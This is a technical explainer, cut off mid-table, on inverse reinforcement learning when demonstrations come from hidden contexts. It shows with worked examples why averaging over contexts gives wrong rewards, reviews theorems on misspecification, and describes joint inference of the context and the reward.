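# Inferring a hidden context when learning a reward from demonstrations

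## Learning a reward from demonstrations made in different contexts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of what someone did to infer the reward they were acting to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. But programmers often cannot write down the reward for a task such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). It is easier to record people who already do the task well. In the largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

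Demonstrations rarely all come from the same situation. For example, drivers may cross a junction on dry tarmac or on ice, and a record of their speeds and positions may not include the state of the road. Researchers call such a background fact, which stays fixed for the whole episode, the context. A learner that does not know the context may attribute a difference in speed to driving preferences when the road conditions caused it.

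### Rewards, long-run values and a noisy expert

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts for 7.29.

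The long-run value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Q depends on both the reward and the transition probabilities. A learner that has only the expert's choices has evidence about Q, but must still infer how much of Q comes from the reward and how much from the transition probabilities.

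If the learner assumed an expert who never errs, a single slip would have probability zero and would rule out the true reward. Most IRL methods therefore assume some noise. A common choice is the Boltzmann expert, who picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value:

P(a | s, ω) = exp(Q(s, a; ω)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b; ω)/α)

Here ω stands for the parameters of the reward, and α, the temperature, sets how noisy the choices are. Take two actions with values 2 and 1. At α = 1 the expert picks the better one 73 percent of the time, at α = 0.25 about 98 percent, and at α = 4 only 56 percent. The likelihood of a whole trajectory τ, meaning one recorded sequence of states and actions, is then a product over its steps:

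P(τ | ω) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, ω) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the choice probabilities contain ω, so if the transition probabilities are known, the learner can drop the other factors when it compares candidate rewards. It still needs the transition probabilities to compute Q, and it has to solve the MDP again for each candidate reward.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, combines this likelihood with a prior over rewards and draws samples from the posterior. Maximum-causal-entropy IRL selects the most random policy among those that accumulate the same features as the expert, such as total distance and number of hills. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, but it uses a "soft" Q, computed by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with α log Σ exp(Q/α). The expert in this model accounts for its own future randomness when it plans, whereas the expert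 in Bayesian IRL plans without accounting for its future mistakes.

Rawat and Rust show that econometricians derive the soft version of the formula differently. In the econometric models, a person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff has a random part that the person sees and the observer does not. This random part is a simple kind of hidden variable because the model draws it independently at every step. A context persists, so its effect on one choice carries over to the next, a pattern that independent noise cannot reproduce.

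### When two rewards count as the same

Different rewards can lead to identical behaviour, so IRL needs a standard for success looser than recovering the exact function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies alone. A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which adds a term built from any function Φ of the state:

r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

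The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so even a Boltzmann expert's choice probabilities stay the same. Scaling does change them, unless α scales too. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping preserves the best policy in every MDP. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any change beyond scaling and shaping can produce a best policy that is suboptimal under the original reward in some MDP.

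*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls adding a constant to every reward a "constant shift". When episodes never end, this is a special case of shaping, because a constant Φ adds the same amount to every reward. When episodes can end, the definition of shaping requires Φ to be zero at the terminal state, so a constant shift no longer qualifies. A bonus for every step then gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

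Some reward functions are equivalent only under particular transition probabilities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe a transformation called S′-redistribution, which shifts reward between possible next states while keeping its expected value constant. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each state, and another gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Both average 1, so the expert's choices cannot distinguish them. If the probability of reaching the first state rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 1.8.

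A similar problem arises when the learned reward depends only on the state and action. Shaping then enters the reward as an average over next states, weighted by the training environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that, as a result, rewards that agree perfectly in the original environment can produce different behaviour in a new one.

Whether such ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the data suffice for an application if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that application. When contexts change the transitions, the application covers several environments. For this problem, a learned reward is correct if it matches the expert's up to positive scaling and potential-based shaping, because only these changes stay harmless when the transitions vary.

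### Contexts that change the world and contexts that change the goal

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gives the standard definition of a contextual MDP, which is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, one for each value of the context θ. The environment sets θ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The paper's examples include blood sugar in diabetes patients, which behaves differently depending on age and gender, and a website with unidentified visitors.

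One could instead include θ in the state and treat the family as a single large MDP. Hallak and colleagues object that this yields separate chains of states with no transitions between them, since a context such as a patient's gender does not change during treatment. They keep one set of states and give each context its own transition table.

The context can change the MDP's dynamics or its reward. A dynamics context changes what actions lead to while the reward stays the same. In the junction example, which *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) also uses, the driver wants to get across safely in both summer and winter, but the car responds differently to the brake. A reward context changes the goal. An ambulance and a bus can share the same road and physical laws, but only the ambulance driver will leave the carriageway to save time. Demonstrators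 with different tastes also give different reward contexts. Many real contexts change both the dynamics and the reward. For example, a patient's age and weight affect how the body responds to a drug and what counts as a healthy blood pressure.

The difficulty of the learner's task depends on who can see θ. If the expert and the learner both see it, the learner can sort the demonstrations by context and, when there are few contexts, fit a separate model to each. If neither sees it, the expert has to act on guesses about θ, and the demonstrations will include actions meant to reveal it, such as braking lightly to test the road. The learner then has to model an expert acting under uncertainty, but doesn't have to infer anything that only the expert knows. The difficulty studied here arises when the expert sees θ and the learner does not.

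Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this problem with two doors. A tiger, worth −100, is behind one door, and gold, worth 10, is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. An agent may listen at the doors before opening one, which gives a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. Over many episodes it opens each door half the time and never listens, so an observer unaware that it knows where the gold is would think it was choosing at random. A learner that pools these episodes and fits a single reward to them can infer the wrong reward.

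### When the learner sees the context too

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in contextual MDPs*, studied the easy case, in which θ is known. Their learner looks for a map from contexts to rewards so that it can also act well in contexts that have no demonstrations.

In the version they analyse, θ is a list of d non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each state has k measured features φ(s). The reward is θᵀWφ(s), where the d × k matrix W takes the place of ω. The transition probabilities depend linearly on θ as well, and the learner knows them. The expert acts optimally in every context, without Boltzmann noise. Write μ(π, θ) for the discounted total of each feature that policy π collects on average in context θ. The learner then minimises

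Loss(W) = E_θ max_π θᵀW [μ(π, θ) − μ(expert, θ)]

For each context, the maximum measures how much the best available policy would outperform the expert if W were the true map. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert's behaviour is optimal under W. Each maximum is taken over functions linear in W, so the loss is convex and a descent method cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, a loss of zero does not identify the expert's own map, because an all-zero W makes every reward zero and therefore every policy optimal.

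Each step of the basic algorithm uses one context and its demonstration. The learner computes the best policy for that context under its current W, totals the features this policy would collect, subtracts the expert's totals, and adjusts W to shrink the difference. One demonstrated trajectory per context is enough, because sampling noise averages out over the steps. The algorithm uses θ to select both the MDP to solve and the rows of W to adjust.

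Belogolovsky and colleagues compared several ways to update W. Projected subgradient descent rescales W to unit length after each step, which keeps it away from the all-zero solution. Its excess loss after T steps shrinks as √(dk)/((1 − γ)√T). Exponential weights multiplies the entries of W by exponential factors and keeps the sum of the entries at one, which improves the √(dk) in that rate to √(log(dk)). With the seven context variables and 5,005 features in their hospital experiment, √(dk) is about 187 and √(log(dk)) is about 3.2. However, exponential weights restricts W to non-negative entries and does not extend to neural networks. Evolution strategies perturbs W at random and needs only values of the loss, but it must compute many of them.

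In the ellipsoid method, an expert monitors the learner and demonstrates only when the learner's policy is noticeably worse than optimal. Each demonstration rules out half of the remaining region of possible W. In theory, this method needs the fewest demonstrations, provided the expert can supply exact feature totals. Belogolovsky and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator with contexts like the ambulance and the bus. All the methods reached the expert's level there, but the descent methods, which could reuse old demonstrations, needed fewer of them than the ellipsoid method.

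For unseen contexts they prove a guarantee in terms of distance. Suppose the learner has already computed optimal policies for contexts θ₁ to θ_N, and a new context θ arrives. If the context affects only the reward, the learner can combine the old policies, choosing in each state the action that looks best under any of them. The loss compared with the optimal policy is then at most

2φ_max/(1 − γ) · minⱼ ‖θ − θⱼ‖∞

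where φ_max bounds the size of the rewards and the norm is the largest difference in any one entry of θ. At γ = 0.9, a new context within 0.01 of an old one costs at most 0.2 φ_max. If the context also changes the transitions, the learner can reuse the policy of a nearby context, with a larger constant that grows with d. Both bounds concern the reuse of policies under a given map W. They put no limit on the damage if W itself is wrong.

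The main application was treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a simulator that Belogolovsky and colleagues built from hospital records, their method generalised to new patients from far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly. They attribute this to the reward varying smoothly with the context while the best action can change abruptly, so a small difference in age may sharply change the right dose. In the simulator, a policy could also earn nearly the full return while often choosing different actions from the expert.

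They then tested the methods on real clinicians' decisions, using 14,591 patient trajectories recorded in four-hour steps, with 60 percent for training and 20 percent each for validation and testing. The context was seven facts about the patient, including age, weight, a coma score and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. They grouped the measurements that changed over time into 5,000 states, and the doses of vasopressors, drugs that maintain blood pressure, into five actions. The true reward is unknown, so they scored each method by how often it chose the clinician's action for patients in the test set.

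| Method | Agreement with clinicians (%) |
|---|---|
| Context-to-reward map, neural network | 83.74 ± 1.02 |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.12 ± 0.82 |
| Context-to-reward map, linear | 45.17 ± 7.14 |

The linear map, the only one of the three to which the convexity results apply, did worst by a wide margin. The network did best, and Belogolovsky and colleagues take its score as a sign that physicians tailor treatment to the patient's context. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Behavioural cloning received the same seven context variables, so lacking them cannot explain why it scored ten points lower, and no network was trained without them to show how much they contributed.

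## Why averaging over contexts can give the wrong reward

Suppose the record leaves out θ, but the learner knows how common each context is, for instance that the junction ices over one day in ten. The learner could average over the contexts with these probabilities and run ordinary IRL on the result. Averaging over an unrecorded variable is a standard statistical technique called marginalising. In IRL, the word covers three calculations. One is the correct treatment of a hidden context, but the other two can produce a reward that the expert does not have.

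### Three calculations called marginalising

In the crudest calculation, the learner pools all the demonstrations, counts how often the expert entered each state, and gives higher rewards to states with higher counts.

A more careful learner uses averaged dynamics. It replaces the contexts' transition probabilities with their average under the prior,

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(s′ | s, a, θ)

and looks for a reward under which a Boltzmann expert in this single environment would make the pooled choices. Such a learner is context-blind, because it fits one reward without asking which context each demonstration came from.

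The correct calculation sums over contexts inside the likelihood of each trajectory:

P(τ | ω) = p(s₀) Σ_θ p(θ) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, ω) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)

The inferred reward can depend on when the learner averages over contexts. If it averages the dynamics before computing long-run values, the expert in its model plans without knowing the context θ. With the sum inside the likelihood, the learner computes a separate Q for each context and averages only the resulting trajectory probabilities, so the modeled expert knows θ, as the real one does. The transition probabilities also stay in this calculation, because where an action led is evidence about θ.

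The shared name invites confusion. Vuorio and colleagues blame the failures of what they call naive IRL on "marginalizing over the context distribution", by which they mean ignoring θ when fitting the reward. Their own method also integrates over contexts, but does so inside the likelihood. (Averaging causes a related problem in learning from preference comparisons, when the people doing the comparing want different things.)

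### Reading rewards off visit frequencies

Vuorio and colleagues give a counterexample with four states and two contexts. From s₀ the expert can go left to s₁ or right to s₂, and it prefers s₁. In the favourable context both states lead to s₃, so the expert goes left. In the other context s₁ leads back to s₀, so the expert goes right to reach s₃.

Let η be the fraction of demonstrations that pass through s₁. A learner that equates reward with visit frequency assigns cη to s₁, c(1 − η) to s₂ and c to s₃, where c is any positive constant. If the expert never errs, η is the probability of the favourable context. The learner then ranks s₂ above s₁ when that probability is below 0.5, and ranks them equal when it is 0.5. This ranking reflects how often the left route was useful, not how much the expert likes s₁.

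A learner that knew the contexts could get the order of the important states right whatever the value of η. Going left in the favourable context shows that r(s₁) > r(s₂), and going right in the other context shows that r(s₂) + γr(s₃) > r(s₁) + γr(s₀). Together these inequalities imply r(s₃) > r(s₀).

The counterexample is a convincing case against using visit frequencies, but they are a poor guide to reward even when there is only one context. If the left route always worked, η would be 1 and the rule would give s₁ and s₃ the same reward, although the expert might pass through s₁ only to get to s₃. Vuorio and colleagues describe the rule as the simplest approach to IRL using the average MDP, but it never uses the averaged transition probabilities. The counterexample therefore doesn't show whether a learner that used them to solve the averaged MDP properly would also infer the wrong reward.

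### The two-route task

A task with one decision is enough to show this. It uses the rewards from an experiment by Vuorio and colleagues, but here each episode ends after a single trip.

The expert starts at s₀ and goes left to s₁, which has reward 0, or right to s₂, which has reward −1. The goal, s₃, has reward 2. In the open context, both routes continue to the goal. In the closed context, only the right route does, because the episode ends at s₁. The Boltzmann expert has temperature α = 0.5, does not discount (γ = 1), and can see which context it is in.

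| Context | Return from going left | Return from going right | Probability that the expert goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.881 |
| Closed | 0 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.119 |

This is a dynamics context. When the left route is closed, the expert goes right only because it has no other way to reach the goal.

Now suppose the left route is open in 10 percent of episodes. In the pooled demonstrations, the probability of going left is 0.1 × 0.881 + 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.195. A context-blind learner is given this probability, the temperature and the averaged dynamics, in which s₁ leads to the goal with probability 0.1. It must infer the rewards r₁, r₂ and R of the states s₁, s₂ and s₃.

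For a Boltzmann expert with two options, the difference in long-run value equals α times the logarithm of the odds. The pooled choices therefore imply a difference of 0.5 × ln(0.1954/0.8046) = −0.708. Under averaged dynamics, going left is worth r₁ + 0.1R and going right is worth r₂ + R, so the learner has

r₁ − r₂ − 0.9R = −0.708

This is one equation in three unknowns, so infinitely many rewards satisfy it. Bayesian IRL uses the prior to choose among them. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and plenty of data, the most probable reward is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here is r₁ = −0.25, r₂ = +0.25 and R = +0.23.

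The learned reward is higher for s₂, the state with the penalty, than for s₁, and slightly higher than for the goal. An agent that plans with this reward and can see the context correctly goes right in the closed context. In the open context, it expects a return of −0.02 from going left and 0.48 from going right, so it goes right again and earns a true return of 1, when going left would have earned 2.

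The failure changes sides when the left route is usually open:

| P(open) | Pooled probability of left | Learned r₁ | Learned r₂ | Learned R | Route when open | Route when closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.23 | right (wrong) | right |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no preference | no preference |
| 0.9 | 0.805 | +0.35 | −0.35 | −0.035 | left | left (wrong) |

With P(open) = 0.9, the learner ranks s₁ and s₂ correctly but gives the goal a small negative reward. In the closed context, the agent then goes left, where the episode ends, and earns 0 when it could have earned 1. With P(open) = 0.5, the expert's preferences cancel in the pooled data, so the learner infers that the expert has no preference, even though it has a clear one in every episode.

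In this task the crude visit-frequency rule sometimes does better than averaged dynamics. At P(open) = 0.9 the expert enters s₁ in 80 percent of episodes, s₂ in 20 percent and the goal in 99 percent. These frequencies happen to rank the three states correctly, and an agent that used them as rewards would choose the right route in both contexts. At P(open) = 0.1 the frequencies rank s₂ above s₁, as in the counterexample.

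The mistakes reduce average return only slightly. At P(open) = 0.1 the agent earns 1.0 per episode out of a possible 1.1, and at P(open) = 0.9 it earns 1.8 out of a possible 1.9. The loss is small because the learned reward fails only in the rarer context. But if someone reopened the left route permanently, an agent using the reward learned at P(open) = 0.1 would earn only half of its possible return in every episode.

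This error doesn't show up in the fit to the data, because each learned reward, combined with the averaged dynamics it came from, reproduces the pooled choice frequency exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes using IRL to imitate an expert, where a wrong reward may be acceptable if the behaviour is good, from using it to find out what the expert wants. A context-blind learner can match the overall proportion of left and right turns and still be wrong about why the expert made them.

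### One equation where two contexts would give two

Most of the error comes from lost information. If the learner could sort the episodes by context, it would have a choice frequency for each, and hence two equations:

Open: r₁ − r₂ = 1

Closed: r₁ − r₂ − R = −1

Subtracting one from the other gives R = 2. The common level of r₁ and r₂ remains unknown, but this doesn't matter because every trip passes through exactly one of the two states. Pooling merges the two frequencies into one number, so the learner can no longer separate the penalty for s₂ from the value of the goal.

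The prior then determines the rewards, even though the data could have done so. The smallest-norm solution divides the −0.708 among the unknowns in proportion to their coefficients in the equation (1, −1 and −0.9), so r₁ becomes negative, and r₂ and R become positive. The only information this step uses about what the expert wants is the single pooled frequency. The learner also gains no information from the expert usually reaching the goal, because reaching it follows from the earlier choice and involves no further choice.

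A different generic prior does not help. A prior that favours sparse rewards, with as many zeros as possible, could yield r₂ = 0.708 and zero for the other two rewards, which would explain the choices at P(open) = 0.1. The agent would again go right in the open context.

Knowing more about the goal's value, R, would help. An agent that can see the context takes the correct route in both contexts whenever r₁ − r₂ lies between 0 and R. Combined with the learner's equation, this requires R to be greater than 0.79, both at P(open) = 0.1 and at P(open) = 0.9. Outside information that the goal is worth more than 0.79 would therefore be enough to correct the agent's routes, even if the learner didn't know that the exact value is 2 and still ignored the contexts.

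### Averaging choices is different from averaging values

Knowing R does not remove the error completely. With R = 2 and P(open) = 0.1, the learner's equation gives r₁ − r₂ = −0.708 + 1.8 = 1.09, while the true difference is 1.

This leftover error arises because choice probabilities are not a linear function of value, so averaging them across contexts does not give the choice probability at the average value. In the averaged dynamics, the true rewards make going left worth 0.2 and going right worth 1. A Boltzmann expert acting in that environment would go left 16.8 percent of the time. The actual experts acted in episodes where going left was worth either 1 more or 1 less than going right, and together they went left 19.5 percent of the time. The learner has to distort the reward to match this higher rate.

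In this example the distortion is mild, and its direction depends on the prior over contexts. When the learner knows R, it estimates r₁ − r₂ as 1.09 at P(open) = 0.1, exactly 1 at 0.5, and 0.91 at 0.9. All three values lie between 0 and 2, so the agent chooses the right route every time.

The distortion grows as the expert becomes more reliable. At α = 0.1 the expert almost never errs, and the pooled probability of going left is close to 0.1, the probability that the route is open. To a context-blind learner, this mixture looks like an expert who often acts against its own interests. Given the low noise, the learner infers that the two routes must be worth nearly the same. With R = 2, its estimate of r₁ − r₂ rises to 1.58, and it approaches 1.8 as α approaches zero. At α = 2, the expert's choices are so noisy that the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, and the estimate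 is 1.01.

### An average taken from the demonstrations

The learner above knew the prior over contexts, perhaps from a simulator. A learner that doesn't know the prior might estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations, but it would get a different average because the expert goes left mostly when the left route is open. At P(open) = 0.1, 45 percent of the demonstrated trips through s₁ reach the goal, although only 10 percent would if travellers chose their routes without knowing the context.

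Going left now looks to the learner like a much better gamble than it is for an uninformed traveller. Since the expert still goes left in only 19.5 percent of episodes, the learner infers a lower reward for s₁. Even with R = 2 known, it estimates r₁ − r₂ as 0.39, compared with 1.09 under the prior's average. More demonstrations would not correct this, because the expert's knowledge of the context still affects which transitions enter the data.

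The same difficulty arises in ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) studies contextual MDPs in which an unobserved context affects both transitions and rewards. It shows that the recorded data do not determine the reward term in the Bellman equation without proxy variables, which are observed quantities related to the hidden context. It uses these proxies to correct the rewards and combines the correction with a "behavior-averaged transition model".

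### Theorems on learning with the wrong transition model

A context-blind learner is a special case of a learner with a false model of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which false models still lead to the right reward. They define a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The learner assumes the expert follows f, but the expert follows g. The learner then picks a reward whose policy under f matches the policy it observed. The model f is robust to g if every reward the learner could pick this way is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f would identify the reward up to equivalence if it were correct.

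They prove that a Boltzmann learner is robust to a wrong temperature and to nothing else, if rewards count as equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order. A wrong α only rescales the values, but ignoring the context can reverse a preference. In the two-route task with P(open) = 0.1, r₁ − r₂ = 10 and R = 11, going left is worth 0.1 more than going right under averaged dynamics, so the learner's model predicts a slight preference for left. But the real expert goes left only 21 percent of the time overall, because it still goes right in most closed episodes. The learner's model predicts a preference for left at every positive temperature, so changing the temperature cannot make it match the expert.

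Skalse and Abate also prove a result about the transition probabilities. Suppose f and g are the same kind of model but use different transition functions, and neither model's policy changes under S′-redistribution of reward between next states. Then f is not robust to g, even if equivalence only requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies. Optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy experts all satisfy the condition on S′-redistribution. The result assumes finitely many states and actions and allows the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state.

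In that paper Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct transition model would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gave a less reassuring answer. In it they measure the error in the reward with the STARC distance. For each reward, they find the version with the smallest norm among all those that differ by shaping or S′-redistribution, and scale it to unit length. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their scaled versions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike.

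They prove that if a behavioural model does not change under S′-redistribution, and the learner's transition function differs from the expert's, however slightly, then the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards are close to orthogonal, so the learned reward is largely unrelated to the true one.

A tiny error can do great damage because S′-redistribution can move any amount of reward between next states. If the learner believes that two next states are equally likely, it cannot detect a change that adds k to the reward for one and subtracts k from the reward for the other. If the true probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, that change shifts the expert's expected reward by 0.02k. When k is 1,000, the shift is 20, which could outweigh everything else in the task.

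This worst case depends on allowing enormous rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of possible rewards could avoid the problem, if the true reward stays in the set. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), another group showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, small errors in the behavioural model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward parameters. Skalse and Abate criticise earlier work of this kind for measuring plain distance between rewards, because two numerically close rewards can rank policies in opposite orders.

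In the two-route task, each reward depends only on the state the expert enters, but this restriction does not rule out wrong rewards. At P(open) = 0.1, adding 0.9k to r₁ and k to R raises the value of both routes by k under averaged dynamics, so the learner cannot detect the change. In the open context, the same change adds 1.9k to the left route and k to the right one. With k = −2, the true rewards 0, −1 and 2 become −1.8, −1 and 0, and an agent using them would take the right route in the open context. Fixing R = 2 rules out every change of this form, which is why it removed most of the error earlier.

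*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more favourable result, extending an earlier single-agent theorem. For every reward compatible with the expert's true policy and environment, there is a close one compatible with the estimated policy and environment. The gap between the two rewards is at most the discounted error in the transition probabilities, weighted by the values of the next states, plus a term for actions that the estimated policy takes and the expert never does.

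This is consistent with Skalse and Abate. Their theorem shows that some compatible rewards are far from the truth, while the multi-agent result guarantees that at least one is near it. Both kinds exist in the two-route task. At P(open) = 0.1, one solution to the learner's equation is only 0.055 from the true rewards, but the learner has no reason to choose it over the smallest-norm solution, which is 2.2 away.

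These theorems compare two single environments, but a mixture of contexts does not always behave like a single environment. It can when there is only one decision. For example, the pooled choices at P(open) = 0.1 match those of an expert with the true rewards in an environment where the left route works 14.6 percent of the time. With several decisions, the context links choices that are far apart. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a navigation task with two left-or-right decisions and one hidden binary context that controls both. The demonstrators go either left twice or right twice. If both patterns are equally common and the routes meet at the same position between the two decisions, a policy that depends only on position will produce routes with one left turn and one right turn half the time. No transition model can fix this,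 because the policy's second turn cannot depend on its first.

### A bound on the loss from mismatched dynamics

An agent can tolerate some error in its reward if it still earns a good return. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the loss for a maximum-causal-entropy learner that matches how often the expert visits each state. They compare the policy it learns from an expert in its own environment with the policy it learns from an expert with different dynamics. Both experts pursue the same reward. The returns of the two policies in the learner's environment differ by at most

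γ|R|max/(1 − γ)² · max over s, a of ‖T_L(· | s, a) − T_E(· | s, a)‖₁

where |R|max is the largest absolute reward, and T_L and T_E are the transition functions of the learner's and the expert's environments. The norm adds up the differences in probability over all next states. The theorem requires γ < 1, an infinite horizon and a reward that depends only on the state. Viano and colleagues exclude rewards for actions because the right action for a given goal depends on the dynamics.

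The bound is informative for small mismatches. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 2 and a mismatch of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.18. But two contexts rarely differ by so little. In the two-route task at P(open) = 0.1, the averaged dynamics at s₁ differ from the open context by 1.8 and from the closed context by 0.2. With γ = 0.9, these differences give bounds of 324 and 36, in a task where no policy can earn more than 2. The bound also applies to returns in the learner's own environment, which for a context-blind learner is an average in which no agent will ever act.

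The method has a more basic problem, which is that the learner may be unable to match the expert's visit frequencies at all. Viano and colleagues write the matching requirement as a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the learner's action probabilities, and the coefficients come from its transition model and the expert's visit frequencies. A matching policy can exist only if the system has a solution, and in the two-route task it has none. At P(open) = 0.1, the expert goes left in 19.5 percent of episodes and reaches the goal in 89.3 percent. Under averaged dynamics, a policy that goes left equally often reaches the goal in only 82.4 percent, because it goes left without knowing whether the route is open. Comparing these goal rates would reveal that the learner's model is wrong, but comparing only the choices at s₀ would show a perfect fit.

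When a matching policy does exist, it may exist in many environments. Viano and colleagues consider a learner that could train in any of several environments, each of which yields a reward that reproduces the expert's visits. The learner does not know the expert's dynamics, so it cannot tell which of these rewards is the expert's. They therefore train a policy to perform well under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the learner's own. In their experiments, this policy's performance was more stable under mismatch than the standard method's. The approach protects a learner that does not know the expert's environment, but it does not use individual trajectories to infer which environment each came from. In the two-route task, the learner could identify the environment from any trip through s₁ by whether the trip reached the goal or stopped short of it.

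## Inferring the context and the reward together

Trips through s₂ are harder to match to a context than trips through s₁, because they reach the goal in both contexts. At P(open) = 0.1, they make up 80 percent of episodes. For those episodes, the learner can only give each context a probability, which depends on what the expert wants, and the learner is still learning that.

Latent inference deals with this circularity by estimating the contexts and the reward together. With a dynamics context, the same reward parameters ω apply in every context, so every demonstration is evidence about them.

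### The gradient of a sum over contexts

Let P(τ | θ, ω) be the probability of a trajectory in context θ, which is a product of transition and choice probabilities. The correct likelihood is then P(τ | ω) = Σ_θ p(θ) P(τ | θ, ω). To improve ω, the learner needs the gradient of its logarithm. Because the gradient of any positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇ log P(τ | ω) = Σ_θ [p(θ) P(τ | θ, ω) / P(τ | ω)] ∇ log P(τ | θ, ω)

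By Bayes' theorem, the factor in square brackets is the context posterior p(θ | τ, ω), the probability of each context given the trajectory and the current reward. The transition probabilities do not contain ω, so they drop out of the last gradient:

∇ log P(τ | ω) = Σ_θ p(θ | τ, ω) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, ω)

The learner therefore computes the gradient that ordinary IRL would use in each context, and averages these gradients under the context posterior. This suggests a loop:

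1. Using the current ω, compute the long-run values in each context and the context posterior for each demonstration.
2. Hold those posteriors fixed and refit ω, counting each demonstration in each context in proportion to its posterior probability.
3. Repeat until ω stops changing.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation, or EM. If the learner computes the posteriors and the refit exactly, no round can lower the likelihood. The learner can also take a single gradient step instead of refitting fully, since the identity guarantees that the step points in a direction of increasing likelihood.

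### What transitions and actions reveal about the context

The context posterior combines the prior with two kinds of evidence:

p(θ | τ, ω) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ, ω)

The transition probabilities measure how well each context explains where the actions led. They don't depend on ω, so the learner can compute them once. The choice probabilities measure how well each context explains why an expert with reward ω would have acted that way, and the learner must recompute them in every round.

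In Bayesian IRL with one known environment, the learner needs the transition probabilities to compute Q, but it can drop the transition factors from the likelihood. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves these factors out because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem. When the context is hidden, the likelihood is a sum over contexts, and each term has its own transition factor, so these factors no longer cancel.

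Earlier work also used an expert's choices as evidence about the environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), Herman, Gindele and colleagues used gradient steps to estimate the reward and an unknown transition model together. Their method accounts for the bias that the expert's policy introduces into the recorded transitions. In a synthetic MDP and a transfer task, it estimated the reward and transition model more accurately and from fewer samples. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) infers a posterior over the dynamics from near-optimal trajectories. Both methods estimate the dynamics of a system, whereas latent inference has to identify which of several known systems produced each trajectory.

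### The two-route task with inferred contexts

At P(open) = 0.1, the demonstrations contain three kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | Share of episodes | P(open) at zero reward | P(open) at the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reaches the goal | 0.088 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, stops at s₁ | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, reaches the goal | 0.805 | 0.100 | 0.015 |

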